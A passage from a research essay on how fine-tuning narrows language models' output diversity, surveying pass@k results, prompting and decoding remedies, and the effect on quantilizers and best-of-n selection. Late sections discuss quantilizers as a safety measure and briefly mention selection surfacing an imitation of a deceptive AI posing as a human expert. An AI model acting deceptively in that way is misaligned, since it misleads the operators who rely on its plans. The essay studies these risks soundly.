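Wu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset with SFT and, separately, with RLVR. On Minerva, the RLVR model solved 41 per cent of problems on a single attempt and the SFT model 36 per cent. After 256 attempts, the SFT model had solved 67 per cent, the pretrained model 63 and the RLVR model 55. The SFT model matched or beat the pretrained model on all six tests. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also found that SFT raised pass@32 considerably. Reinforcement learning after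 SFT then slightly lowered pass@32, but it raised pass@32 when applied directly to the same pretraining checkpoint.

These findings are consistent if the training examples matter more than the training method. SFT on long solutions from a much stronger model can add correct answers faster than it removes them, whereas ten passes over reworded school problems mostly remove them. The tool-use study is an exception, since its SFT model did worse than both the pretrained model and the one trained by reinforcement learning.

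### Preference tuning and the Olmo 3 results

For preference tuning the evidence is thin. None of these studies measured pass@k before and after RLHF on human ratings. Olmo 3, with its published checkpoint for every stage, at least allows a test of DPO. Karouzos and colleagues report these pass@16 scores:

| Task | Pretrained | Instruct, after SFT | Instruct, after DPO | Finished Instruct | Finished Think |
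|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 75.6% | 83.2% | 81.6% | 81.2% | 78.8% |
| Geometry | 50.3% | 61.0% | 54.9% | 63.3% | 59.7% |
| Short Python programs | 54.0% | 54.8% | 53.6% | 53.2% | 58.0% |
| Questions that invite misconceptions | 28.5% | 24.0% | 20.8% | 19.6% | 19.3% |

DPO lowered pass@16 on all four tasks here, and on five of the eight checkable tasks in the study. Most of the drops are small, and the finished models still beat the pretrained one in algebra and geometry. On school mathematics every model scored between 94 and 97 per cent, so the pretrained model can solve nearly all of these problems, but not reliably.

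On the questions about misconceptions, by contrast, pass@16 fell by nearly a third from the pretrained model's level on both routes, while the RL-Zero models, which skipped SFT and DPO, stayed at 28 to 31 per cent. This is the clearest case in Olmo 3 of tuning making correct answers harder to find. However, the pretrained model got only 10 per cent right on a single attempt, so the marking may require quite specific wording.

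Sixteen attempts are too few to test for the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found at tens and hundreds of attempts. The RL-Zero models all had a higher pass@16 than the pretrained model in algebra and geometry, but the pretrained model could still overtake them at 256 attempts.

Karouzos and colleagues also tried majority voting, which takes the most common final answer among the 16. On school mathematics, this raised the pretrained model's score from 56 to 80 per cent but the finished Think model's by only 0.4 points. Think already scored 93 per cent and had little room to improve, so the contrast exaggerates the effect of its lack of variety. A fairer comparison is between two models that both scored about 49 per cent in algebra. Voting added 15 points for an RL-Zero model and 7 for the Think model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, whose correct answers were half as varied.

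### From checkable problems to open-ended ones

The same method works for open-ended tasks. Experts would set a quality bar, mark n answers from each model and count the c that clear it. The same formula would then give the chance that k answers include at least one good one. The only obstacle is the amount of marking, since experts would have to judge 3,000 answers to each prompt.

These results carry over less well to open-ended work such as research proposals and stories. In mathematics, RLVR rewards exactly what the test measures, so the loss of a correct answer is an unintended side effect of training. In open-ended work, the reward is a prediction of what raters like. If raters prefer the familiar, as Zhang and colleagues' evidence on typicality suggests, the reward itself will lead training to make some excellent answers less likely, and the losses could be larger than any reported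 in this section.

Pass@k on checkable problems also does not detect some losses of variety that would matter on other tasks. Any correct answer to a competition problem counts the same, so a model that can still find only one of twenty different solutions scores no lower. Good research proposals differ in value, so a model that stops writing some of them may lose the best one.

A pretrained model's lead at 256 attempts is useful only if someone can recognize the right answer among the 256. A program can check a sum instantly, but a rare good research proposal may go unnoticed among hundreds of poor ones. In that case, a tuned model that offers a decent proposal on the first try could be more useful.

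## Attempts to recover the lost outputs

A different prompt or sampling method might recover a good answer that tuning has only made unlikely, but not one that tuning has erased. Attempts to restore variety are therefore possible remedies and also evidence about what tuning did to the model.

A language model sampled without restrictions gives every text some probability, so "erased" needs a practical definition. An output is erased if no feasible number of samples produces it under any prompt that doesn't already describe it. It is merely unlikely if it seldom appears under the ordinary prompt but does appear under another. The definition excludes prompts that describe the output because they can supply the idea. For example, a model that writes a good poem about a heron when asked for one hasn't shown that it would ever choose that subject without the request.

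### Prompting for different answers

In the NoveltyBench study, Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary repeated sampling with three other ways of getting eight answers from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro:

- Paraphrasing the request before each attempt helped only slightly.
- A system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model to give every user a novel answer also helped only slightly.
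- Asking for a different answer each time, with the earlier answers still in view, brought all three models roughly level with the eight human writers.

With the third method, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro beat the human writers on the utility score, which gives no credit for repeated answers and little for poor ones. At least some of the extra answers were therefore both distinct and good, if the reward model graded them accurately.

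This could work without any change to the model. Suppose a model names the oak 95 per cent of the time and the rowan 1 per cent of the time. If the conversation rules out the oak and the other probabilities keep their proportions, the rowan's share rises to 20 per cent. Ten independent attempts would probably miss the rowan, but it now appears within a few turns.

Verbalized Sampling, developed by a different team (the Zhang and colleagues who measured raters' preference for typical text), asks a model for several answers in one reply. A typical prompt requests five answers, each with a numerical probability, and may add that every probability should be below 0.10. The idea is that a narrowed model gives the most likely response to any prompt, which is one particular joke if the prompt asks for a joke, but a list of several if it asks for a distribution of jokes. When the team asked Claude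 4 Sonnet for a distribution of US states, the stated probabilities came close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining corpus. Direct requests mostly produced a few states, such as California and Texas.

The most informative test had Tülu 3 70B continue poems at each stage of its tuning. With direct requests, embedding diversity fell from the pretrained model's 45.4 per cent to 20.8 per cent after SFT and 10.8 per cent after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at about 30 per cent throughout tuning, and after DPO it was still two thirds of the pretrained model's score.

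Nearly everything that DPO removed under direct prompting was still available under another prompt, which suggests that DPO suppressed these outputs rather than erasing them. The remaining third is harder to interpret because it could include good poems that SFT erased or just the pretrained model's incoherent ones. The comparison also somewhat overstates how much the prompt recovers, because a model that writes five poems in one reply can make each one different from the others, while the pretrained model wrote each of its poems separately.

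The standard version of the prompt lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models, and versions that added step-by-step reasoning or several rounds of requests improved it in larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The added diversity seems to have had some practical value. The team had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition mathematics questions, and trained three small models on each set. The small models' average accuracy on three tests was 32.8 per cent without this training, 30.6 per cent after training on questions requested one at a time, and 36.1 to 37.5 per cent after training on questions from the different forms of Verbalized Sampling.

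It is less clear that the probabilities in the prompt do anything. The team also tested a plain request for a list, and had people rate how different pairs of outputs were on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the list alone accounts for almost all of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that Verbalized Sampling does about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all possible answers. On simple questions with many right answers, the plain request covered 92.8 per cent of them within 100 answers from GPT-4o, and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6 per cent. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 89.3 per cent. Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite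 on similar questions, so the exact wording probably matters. Whichever prompt is better, asking for many answers together recovers a lot of the lost outputs.

Rewording a request for a single answer recovers less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about" a topic. They used 12 topics and collected 50 answers to each version from each of 15 models. Some rewordings asked for creativity or an unexpected subject, one told the model to avoid whatever most language models would write, and one told it to act as a poet known for startling images. All five raised embedding diversity. The poet prompt raised it most, and the effective number of dimensions spanned by one model's answers rose from 17.4 to 28.9.

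When a language model labelled each answer's core idea, the effective number of ideas rose only slightly with the poet prompt, from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most common idea fell from 48 per cent of the answers that could be labelled to about 34 per cent under the strongest rewordings. If those labels are right, the other ideas became about a quarter more common on average. But the share of answers the model couldn't label rose from 20 per cent to around 40 per cent, and nobody checked whether the stranger metaphors were good.

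Another approach is to vary the language in which a model reasons. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing languages raises the maximum diversity a model can reach and broadens the cultural knowledge and values in its answers.

### Removing the reasoning text

Writing out reasoning before an answer could itself make the answers less varied. Karouzos and colleagues tested this on the Olmo 3 Think models by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section, so the model answered directly.

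Removing the reasoning lowered accuracy by 8 per cent on requests with checkable constraints, 18 per cent on school mathematics and 32 per cent on geometry. It restored little of the lost diversity. The largest gain in embedding distance was 0.046, on stories, where tuning had removed 0.34. On requests with constraints, it restored 0.025 of the 0.153 lost. On mathematics, the final answers differed from one another more than before, which together with the lower accuracy suggests a wider range of mistakes.

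Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse comes from the model's weights rather than the format of its replies. That seems right for Olmo 3, although nobody had trained the Think models to answer without reasoning, so they were likely to do poorly without it. Switching off reasoning had a larger effect in Parikh's one-word census, where it made most models' answers less conventional. Naming a tree, for example, needs no reasoning, so those models had little accuracy to lose.

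### Temperature and min-p

Raising the sampling temperature is the oldest remedy. If a model assigns a token probability p, sampling at temperature t uses p^(1/t), with the results rescaled to sum to 1. Temperatures above 1 make unlikely tokens more likely, which should make both rare good answers and errors more common.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, explain why raising the sampling temperature tends to add more errors than good rare outputs. They separate precision, the share of outputs that are plausible, from recall, the share of plausible outputs that the model covers. At most points in a text, only a tiny fraction of the vocabulary makes sense, but a language model gives every token some probability. A higher temperature therefore shifts probability to all the wrong tokens at once.

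If each token in a 200-token answer has a 0.1 per cent chance of being nonsense, about 82 per cent of answers contain no nonsense. If a higher temperature raises the chance to 2 per cent per token, fewer than 2 per cent of answers contain none. Even if that temperature made the model ten times as likely to start on a rare good idea, the model would complete the idea without nonsense only about a fifth as often as before.

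Verine and colleagues proved that recall must eventually fall as temperature rises in a simplified model of text, then tested real models. As temperature rose on a toy arithmetic task, recall increased at first and then dropped to zero. On story writing and 165 hard programming problems, recall improved little or not at all before falling. Lowering the temperature usually made outputs more accurate and less varied.

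Min-p sampling is meant to produce the varied text of a high temperature without the nonsense. At each step it discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. If the fraction is 0.1, the cut-off is 6 per cent when the most likely token has a probability of 60 per cent, and 0.5 per cent when it has a probability of 5 per cent. This leaves more tokens to choose from when no single token is very likely.

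Jiang and colleagues tried it in their Hivemind study, with that fraction and a temperature of 2. Fewer pairs of answers were nearly identical, but 81 per cent still had a similarity above 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 54 to 61 per cent of pairs with different ideas also exceed 0.7, so the 81 per cent figure overstates the repetition.

Researchers dispute whether min-p increases diversity at all. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), Schaeffer and two co-authors reanalysed the human ratings that min-p's developers had collected. According to a later account by Schaeffer and colleagues, the developers had left out a third of the scores, and the full set showed no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, diversity or the trade-off between them. The developers ran a second human evaluation with a different task and rubric, and interpreted its results as support for min-p. The critics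 reanalysed those results and again found no advantage. If they are right, min-p's failure in the Hivemind study shows little about other remedies.

### Switching between pretrained and tuned models

A more effective decoding method uses the pretrained model alongside the tuned one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, first compared the two models to measure the potential gain. On real users' open-ended requests, ten samples from the pretrained Llama 3 8B contained 8.13 different answers on average, with an average quality score of 1.28, compared with 2.58 answers and a score of 7.62 for the tuned version.

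The BACo method writes one answer with both the pretrained and the tuned model, choosing between them for each word. In the best version, the tuned model supplies the next word if its most likely token is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the pretrained model supplies it when its own most likely token has a probability below a threshold, a sign that the text could go in several directions. With a higher threshold, the pretrained model writes more of the text and answers are more varied. The pretrained model contributes most near the start of an answer, where the subject is still undecided.

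Wang and colleagues varied each method's settings, plotted diversity against quality, and scored the method by the area under the curve. BACo scored 0.403, compared with 0.261 for an earlier method of combining two models and 0.186 for the tuned model alone. Switching between models at random made the wording more varied but added little variety of meaning. Combining two tuned models gave almost no benefit, so the extra variety came from the pretrained model.

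Four expert raters also preferred BACo. On NoveltyBench prompts, they judged its answers more diverse than the tuned model's 79 per cent of the time and rated their quality at 4.04 out of 5, against 2.83. Such a large gain in quality is odd, because BACo combines the tuned model with a base model that writes much worse. The tuned model's answers in this comparison had an automatic quality score of 5.93, well below its 7.62 in the first experiment, so they may have been sampled at a high temperature. Its answers at an ordinary temperature might have been rated higher.

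Wang and colleagues also ran BACo on the Hivemind prompts, with its threshold set to match min-p's quality. The share of results with a similarity below 0.6 was 15 per cent for BACo, 8 per cent for min-p and 5 per cent for ordinary top-p sampling. So min-p may increase variety after all, but only slightly.

BACo is poor evidence about what tuning erased, because the ideas it recovers may never have been in the tuned model. It does show that outputs can have much of the pretrained model's variety and most of the tuned model's polish, but it requires the pretrained model, which isn't available for most leading commercial models.

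### Training for variety

Several teams have instead changed the training. Ordinary preference tuning might train a model to prefer the best-scoring of several sampled answers. Diverse Preference Optimization, which Lanchantin and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains it to prefer an uncommon answer that clears a quality bar over a common one that doesn't. If a model suggests a congestion charge in five answers and paying drivers to stay away in one, and both ideas clear the bar, the payment becomes the preferred answer.

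Chung and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to creative writing by giving more weight in training to good examples that differ from others for the same prompt. Both methods target rare good outputs, but they can promote only answers that appear in the sample or the dataset. Wang and colleagues say this family of methods is effective at raising diversity, but warn that changing the model's distribution may weaken its safety or helpfulness.

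Verine and colleagues changed the training loss to put more emphasis on covering the data. On story writing, the best of their losses raised a small Olmo model's recall from 8.9 to 12.6 per cent, while precision stayed at 81 per cent. With an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, recall rose from 4.4 to 26.9 per cent, but precision fell from 83.3 to 57.1 per cent.

Their results on simple programming problems need more care, because they define recall there as pass@100 minus pass@1. A model can raise that difference just by getting worse at single attempts. Adding the two numbers back together gives pass@100:

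| Training loss | Olmo 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| Coverage loss "c-Div" | 76.2% | 51.6% |
| Coverage loss "λ-PR" | 54.5% | 50.4% |

With both losses, the Olmo model's "recall" rose, but the share of problems it solved in 100 attempts fell. Only the Llama model became more likely to eventually find a correct answer.

Springer and colleagues had the most success, with a method that starts in pretraining. They put short tags before each passage of the pretraining text, giving details such as its topic, location and characters, so that the model learned to predict a wide range of tags. During SFT, they put similar tags before each example answer but did not train the model to predict them. The model learned to write an answer from given tags without learning the narrow range of subjects in the examples. When it receives a request, it first produces tags,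 such as a location in Baghdad, and then an answer that fits them.

This closed about 85 per cent of the gap in story diversity between the pretrained model and ordinary SFT in a model with 2.5 billion parameters, 73 per cent in one with 0.6 billion, and 56 per cent in one with 1 billion. The largest model averaged 62.3 per cent accuracy on nine standard tests, compared with 62.4 per cent after ordinary SFT, and its stories were more varied at the same judged quality.

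One of the team's checks bears on whether tuning erases outputs or only makes them unlikely. When the same tuned model answered without first producing tags, its diversity score fell from 8.30 to 7.01, close to the 6.88 of ordinary SFT. The same weights can evidently produce a wide or a narrow range of stories, depending on the few words that come first.

The method only works on models that had the tags in pretraining, so developers can't add it to existing models. The three models tested were very small by current standards and went through SFT only, so nobody knows whether the variety would survive preference tuning. Two other recent methods also add a way to steer the model's output. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to tie different kinds of answer to explicit mode tokens. *PRISM* (2026) makes diversity adjustable when sampling, and reports that this preserved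 variety during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, whereas starting from a standard SFT model led to collapse.

### Whether the remedy has to come in training

Jiang and colleagues originally concluded from the min-p result that robust solutions were needed in training. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that one sampler's failure shows nothing about other methods, and that the Hivemind paper hadn't tested any change to training either. They also pointed out that a prompting remedy doesn't have to burden users, since a company can reword their requests behind the scenes.

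The October 2026 revision of the Hivemind paper withdraws most of the contested claim. It calls decoding strategies and similar methods "an important part of the solution" and describes training as another crucial component of a broader approach. Its remaining argument is that a model with varied outputs by default is more convenient, because it doesn't depend on users to choose the right settings.

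Karouzos and colleagues claim that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning that fixing it requires a change in training. Their experiment doesn't support so general a claim, because it tested only one intervention, removing the reasoning text, which was unpromising. Verbalized Sampling recovered far more on poems, though in a different model. Springer and colleagues, however, found that prompts for brainstorming or for several stories at once left every tuned model well short of its pretrained original.

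These results are easier to reconcile if one separates getting several good ideas on request from changing the model's answers to an ordinary prompt. Prompting is often enough for the first, when the user can ask for a list, but the second requires a change to the decoding or the training. NoveltyBench makes this point about its own best result, in which variety appeared only when users prompted for it.

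### What a recovered answer proves

If a tuned model gives a good, unusual answer under a new prompt, tuning did not erase that answer, unless the prompt itself suggested the idea. But this does not show how likely the answer is under the ordinary prompt. Suppose the idea of paying drivers to stay away appears in one of every 100,000 ordinary answers about traffic but in half of all lists of twenty suggestions. The model can still produce the idea, but someone who samples 1,000 ordinary answers has only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it.

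The reverse inference, that an output was erased because prompts failed to recover it, is even weaker, since another prompt might succeed. Such experiments can make erasure more plausible but can't prove it. The third of the poem diversity in Tülu 3 that was not recovered is about the strongest evidence so far.

A recovered diversity score is weaker evidence than a recovered answer, because the score doesn't show which outputs produced it. The poems that restored two thirds of Tülu 3's diversity score could be quite different from those the pretrained model wrote. Some answers are also more likely than others to appear in a list, so an idea too unusual to appear as an ordinary answer may also be missing from the list.

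None of these recovery experiments tracked individual answers. A better test would collect good answers that the pretrained model gives about once in a thousand tries, then measure how often the tuned model gives each one under the ordinary prompt and under a prompt such as Verbalized Sampling. An answer that fell to one in a million under the ordinary prompt but rose to one in a hundred under the new one would be suppressed but reachable, while one that stayed at one in a million under every prompt would be lost for most purposes.

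## What the measured losses would do to a quantilizer

A quantilizer's chance of returning an outstanding output depends on the share of such outputs in the base distribution and on q, the top fraction of that distribution from which it samples. Tuning changes the share. An operator can compensate for a smaller share by lowering q, but this loosens the limit on harm.

### When outstanding outputs become rarer

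Suppose outstanding outputs make up 1 per cent of a pretrained model's distribution, and the utility function correctly ranks them above everything else. A quantilizer with q of 1 per cent then returns one every time. If tuning cuts their share to 0.01 per cent, they make up only a hundredth of the top 1 per cent, so the quantilizer has a 1 per cent chance of returning one. A single random draw from the pretrained model has the same chance.

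Shrinking q to 0.01 per cent brings the success rate back to 100 per cent, but it raises the limit on expected harm from 100 to 10,000 times the tuned model's average. Accepting a lower success rate reduces this limit proportionally. For a success rate s and a good mass g, q has to be g/s, so the limit is s/g times the model's average harm. At a 50 per cent success rate, the limit is 50 times the average for the pretrained model and 5,000 times the average for the tuned one.

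When the quantilizer misses, it still returns one of the tuned model's better outputs, which may be nearly as good. In the earlier bell curves for expert ratings, the pretrained model averages 40 with a wide spread and the tuned model averages 70 with a narrow spread. The top 10 per cent of outputs average about 75 for the pretrained model and 84 for the tuned model. For the top 1 per cent, the averages are about 93 and 91. The pretrained model has the higher average once q falls below roughly 1.5 per cent. The better base can therefore depend on how hard the operator intends to select, because a wide spread matters more as selection becomes more severe.

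### Weighing good mass against harm

Tuning also removes harmful outputs, so the multiplier applies to a smaller average. Write C for the base distribution's average harm, and set q equal to the good mass g, the largest value at which a quantilizer with an accurate utility always succeeds. The limit on expected harm is then C/g. It follows that the tuned model has the lower limit only if tuning cuts average harm by a larger factor than it cuts good mass. This is simple arithmetic on Taylor's bound, not a published result. Some made-up figures show how it works:

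| | Average harm | Good mass | Limit on expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 2 | 1% | 200 |
| Tuned, somewhat safer | 0.5 | 0.01% | 5,000 |
| Tuned, far safer | 0.01 | 0.01% | 100 |

If tuning makes outstanding outputs 100 times rarer, it must cut average harm by a factor of more than 100 to lower the quantilizer's limit on expected harm. With an ordinary quality bar, tuning usually lowers the limit, because a larger share of outputs meets the bar. If that share rises from 5 to 90 per cent while average harm falls from 2 to 0.5, the limit drops from 40 to about 0.6.

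On the harm side of this comparison, showing that tuning had cut the rate of harmful outputs from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 samples with no harmful outputs, by the same 3/n rule that applies to unsolved problems. This assumes that someone could recognize the harm.

Lowering the limit on expected harm also doesn't always reduce the harm itself. Suppose that, of the pretrained model's 2 units of average harm, 1.99 come from openly malicious answers that the utility function ranks near the bottom. A quantilizer with q of 1 per cent never returns those answers. Dividing the remaining 0.01 units by q gives an expected harm of at most 1 unit, far below the limit of 200. Tuning that removed only the malicious answers would lower the limit but leave the quantilizer's behaviour almost unchanged. Tuning helps more if it removes harms that the utility function doesn't account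 for, but raters may well miss those too.

### Best-of-n as an approximate quantilizer

The easiest way to approximate a quantilizer is best-of-n sampling. An output with probability p has at most an np chance of being among the n draws, so its probability can rise at most n-fold, as with best-of-16 in the summarizing experiment. Expected harm is therefore at most n times the base distribution's average, which is the quantilizer's bound with n in place of 1/q.

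Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probabilities. If no two outputs have the same score, the chance of returning output y is

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

where F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores lower. The formula shows how best-of-n differs from a quantilizer with the same cap. A 1 per cent quantilizer multiplies the probability of everything above its cut-off by 100. Best-of-100 multiplies the probability of the very best outputs by nearly 100, but that of outputs at the edge of the top 1 per cent by only about 37, and it sometimes returns outputs from below that edge.

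With a perfect checker, best-of-n succeeds whenever at least one of its draws is good. Its success rate is pass@k, with k equal to n. At the same cap of 100, the two methods compare as follows:

| Good mass | 1% quantilizer | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1% |

Best-of-n never does better than the quantilizer on this measure, but it does almost as well when good outputs are rare. To succeed 95 per cent of the time, best-of-n needs about 300 draws if good outputs have a total probability of 1 per cent, and about 30,000 if that probability is 0.01 per cent.

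Beirami and colleagues also showed that log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula commonly used for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base distribution, is only an upper bound. The bound keeps growing with n, but for a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The divergence is similarly limited for a model that has collapsed onto a few answers, because extra draws mostly repeat earlier answers.

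### Scorers that make mistakes

These figures all assume an accurate utility function. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) worked out what happens when the scorer is imperfect. They measure coverage with a coefficient, which is how many times rarer a target set of answers is under the model than under an ideal policy that gives only those answers. A higher coefficient means worse coverage. If the ideal policy is the model restricted to its good outputs, every good output becomes 1/g times as likely, so the coefficient is 1/g.

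The scorer's root-mean-square error on the model's own outputs is ε. Huang and colleagues prove a bound on how far best-of-n falls short of the ideal policy, and the bound has two terms. The first shrinks exponentially once n exceeds 1/g, because the draws then very likely include a good output. The second grows as ε√n, because more draws make it more likely that a bad output is scored too highly and selected. If the good mass g falls 100-fold, best-of-n needs 100 times as many draws, which makes the second term ten times as large.

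Huang and colleagues prove that every selection method has some case in which the shortfall is at least a quarter of √(ε²/g). On a quality scale from 0 to 1, with ε at 0.02, that is 0.05 when good mass is 1 per cent and 0.5 when it is 0.01 per cent. The expression resembles the limit on harm, with squared error in place of average harm. A tuned model could therefore make up for lost good mass if the scorer's squared error on its outputs fell by a larger factor than good mass did. Much smaller errors are plausible, since developers often train reward models on tuned models' answers.

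Experiments by Huang and colleagues show that heavy selection with a weak scorer can give less accurate answers than picking one at random. They drew answers to school mathematics problems from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent compared with a single random answer. Using a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead raised it by 13.1 per cent.

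*Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, a 2024 paper, contains what amounts to a small test of quantilization, though not under that name. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024) ranks 50 answers to each problem with two reward models and reports the share of correct answers among the best 1, 5, 10 and 25. That share is the success rate of picking at random from the group. On the competition problems in the MATH dataset, the results were:

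| Pick at random from | Equivalent q | Weaker scorer | Stronger scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 2% | 43.8% | 51.7% |
| Top 5 | 10% | 45.8% | 51.1% |
| Top 10 | 20% | 46.9% | 50.3% |
| Top 25 | 50% | 46.1% | 47.0% |

A random pick from the top ten beat the top-ranked answer with the weaker scorer, but the top-ranked answer was best with the stronger one. So an operator with a mediocre utility function has a reason to keep q fairly large even when harm isn't a concern, and very rare outputs matter much less when q is large.

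Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which resembles a quantilizer. It discards every output that scores below a cut-off and raises the probabilities of the rest in proportion to how far their scores exceed it. Like a quantilizer, it limits how much any output's probability can rise, and its guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of draws grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty from the scores of atypical outputs, where the scorer is least reliable. That should stop many false positives, but rare good outputs are also atypical, so the penalty could suppress the outputs that a search of the tail was meant to find.

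### Three kinds of task

How much the lost outputs matter depends on what the operator wants. In the simplest case, any correct answer will do, so only the total probability of a correct answer matters, and collapse onto one method of solution is harmless. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between covering a final answer and covering a whole response. A model covers an answer well if it often reaches that answer by any line of reasoning, which is easier than covering every line of reasoning that leads there.

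On most problems of this kind, the tuned model puts more probability on good answers and is the better base. The pretrained model can be better where tuning has made every correct answer rare, which is why pretrained models sometimes score higher on pass@k when k is large. If the success rate on a hard problem falls from 2 to 0.1 per cent, the multiplier needed to guarantee success rises from 50 to 1,000. An operator who can check answers could try the tuned model first and use the pretrained one only if it fails, but the limit on harm would then be the sum of the two models' limits.

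In the second case, only one unusual solution solves the task, or one is far better than the rest. Total good mass can then be misleading. Suppose a pretrained model gives good answers 5 per cent of the time and the unusual one 0.1 per cent, while a tuned model gives good answers 90 per cent of the time and the unusual one 0.001 per cent. If the utility function scores all good answers equally, and q equals each model's good mass, the quantilizer returns the unusual answer once in 50 attempts with the pretrained model and once in 90,000 with the tuned one. If the utility function ranks the unusual answer first, the quantilizer needs a multiplier of 1,000 with the pretrained model and 100,000 with the tuned one to return it every time.

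Chen and colleagues' coverage profile captures this kind of loss. It is the share of a target distribution's outputs that the model makes at least N times rarer than the target does. They prove that best-of-n with about N draws falls short of the target by roughly that share. If half of the good answers become 1,000 times rarer, a hundred draws can't make up for it, even if the other half become common enough to keep the total probability of a good answer the same. In a graph-reasoning experiment, coverage sometimes got worse during ordinary next-token training while the KL divergence from the data kept falling, so a developer who tracked only this average measure of fit would have missed the loss.

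In the third case, the operator wants many different good answers. A quantilizer with q equal to good mass returns good answers in the same proportions as the base model, so its variety depends on how varied the base model's good answers are. Suppose there are ten good ideas. The pretrained model gives each 0.5 per cent of the time, while the tuned model gives one of them 81 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent. Ten draws from the quantilizer would produce an average of about 6.5 different ideas with the pretrained model and about two with the tuned one.

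Yet every idea is more likely under the tuned model. If the operator instead draws 200 raw answers and keeps each good idea once, the tuned model yields about 8.8 ideas and the pretrained model about 6.3, so the tuned model is the better base in this example. If tuning had cut the nine less common ideas to 0.01 per cent each, the tuned model would be much worse, yielding only about 1.2 ideas from 200 draws. Keeping several answers also limits harm, because if harms add up, the expected total from n draws is at most n times the average harm of one draw.

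Telling those two situations apart requires knowing the probabilities of particular good outputs, which raw diversity scores don't provide. Asking the model for a list may help in the last two cases, but the new prompt creates a new base distribution with its own average harm.

### From texts to plans

The evidence on tuned models comes mostly from stories, short programs, school mathematics and one-word answers. A quantilizer meant as a safe optimizer might rank whole plans, such as how to run a company's computer network for a month. It is uncertain whether tuning narrows plans as much as it narrows stories. Plans have to work, which leaves less room for harmless variety, and the results on tool use were more favourable to reinforcement learning than those on mathematics.

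Trust in a model's text doesn't transfer easily to acting on that text either. People write many plans they would never carry out, in fiction, in jokes or in anger. The average harm of a pretrained model's text may be low because most readers ignore it, but the average harm of executing that text could be far higher, and the cost bound depends on the harm of executing it. A tuned model that has learned to give advice people can act on may therefore have a bigger safety advantage in planning than its answers to ordinary questions suggest.

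Plans are also harder to score than programs, and scoring errors matter most when good plans are rare. Suppose the utility function gives top marks to every outstanding plan but also to one in 1,000 of the others. If outstanding plans make up 1 per cent of the distribution, about 91 per cent of the plans with top marks are outstanding. If they make up 0.01 per cent, only about 9 per cent are. Shrinking q can't fix this, because the utility function gives both groups the same score. To keep the share at 91 per cent, the false positive rate would also have to fall 100-fold.

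A pretrained model probably produces more false positives. Its unusual outputs include nonsense, fiction and bad advice as well as insight, and an imperfect scorer may rate some of them highly for the wrong reasons. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about building quantilizers from models of human text, describes a more worrying version of this problem. Someone who prompts such a model for a good person's plan may get the plan of someone who only believes they are good. As q shrinks, the selected texts come from less and less typical authors, perhaps including an imitation of a deceptive AI posing as a human expert.

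According to the post, quantilizing adds little because whatever makes a quantilizer more powerful than the underlying model also makes it more dangerous. One reply objects that a quantilizer should be compared with an ordinary optimizer, not with the model alone. That is fair, since the bound was never meant to make selection risk-free. The reply also argues that unsafe training data is a bigger problem than the statistical trade-off, which is a reason to care about the average harm C at least as much as q.

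### Whether anyone has tried it

No one seems to have published an experiment that quantilizes both the pretrained and tuned versions of the same language model. Carey's test, the only explicit test of quantilizers discussed here, used recordings of people, not a language model. The pass@k comparisons come closest, since each tests best-of-n with a perfect checker on models before and after tuning. But they measure usefulness and include no hidden harm that the checker could miss.

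Code would be a practical place to start. Researchers could have a model write programs before and after instruction tuning, using a utility function that rewards passing tests and running fast. They could then count the security flaws that the utility function ignores, at several values of q. The experiment would show how much utility the top fraction adds and how many security flaws come with it.

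Building a quantilizer for very small q is also hard. Best-of-n needs no training, but at a q of 0.01 per cent it takes thousands of draws for each answer. In a comment thread on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, one participant calls how to train a quantilizer an open problem. Carey trained networks to imitate the top-ranked recordings. The equivalent for a language model would be SFT on its own best outputs, but that would produce another tuned model, which might lose rare outputs again.

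### The case for each base distribution

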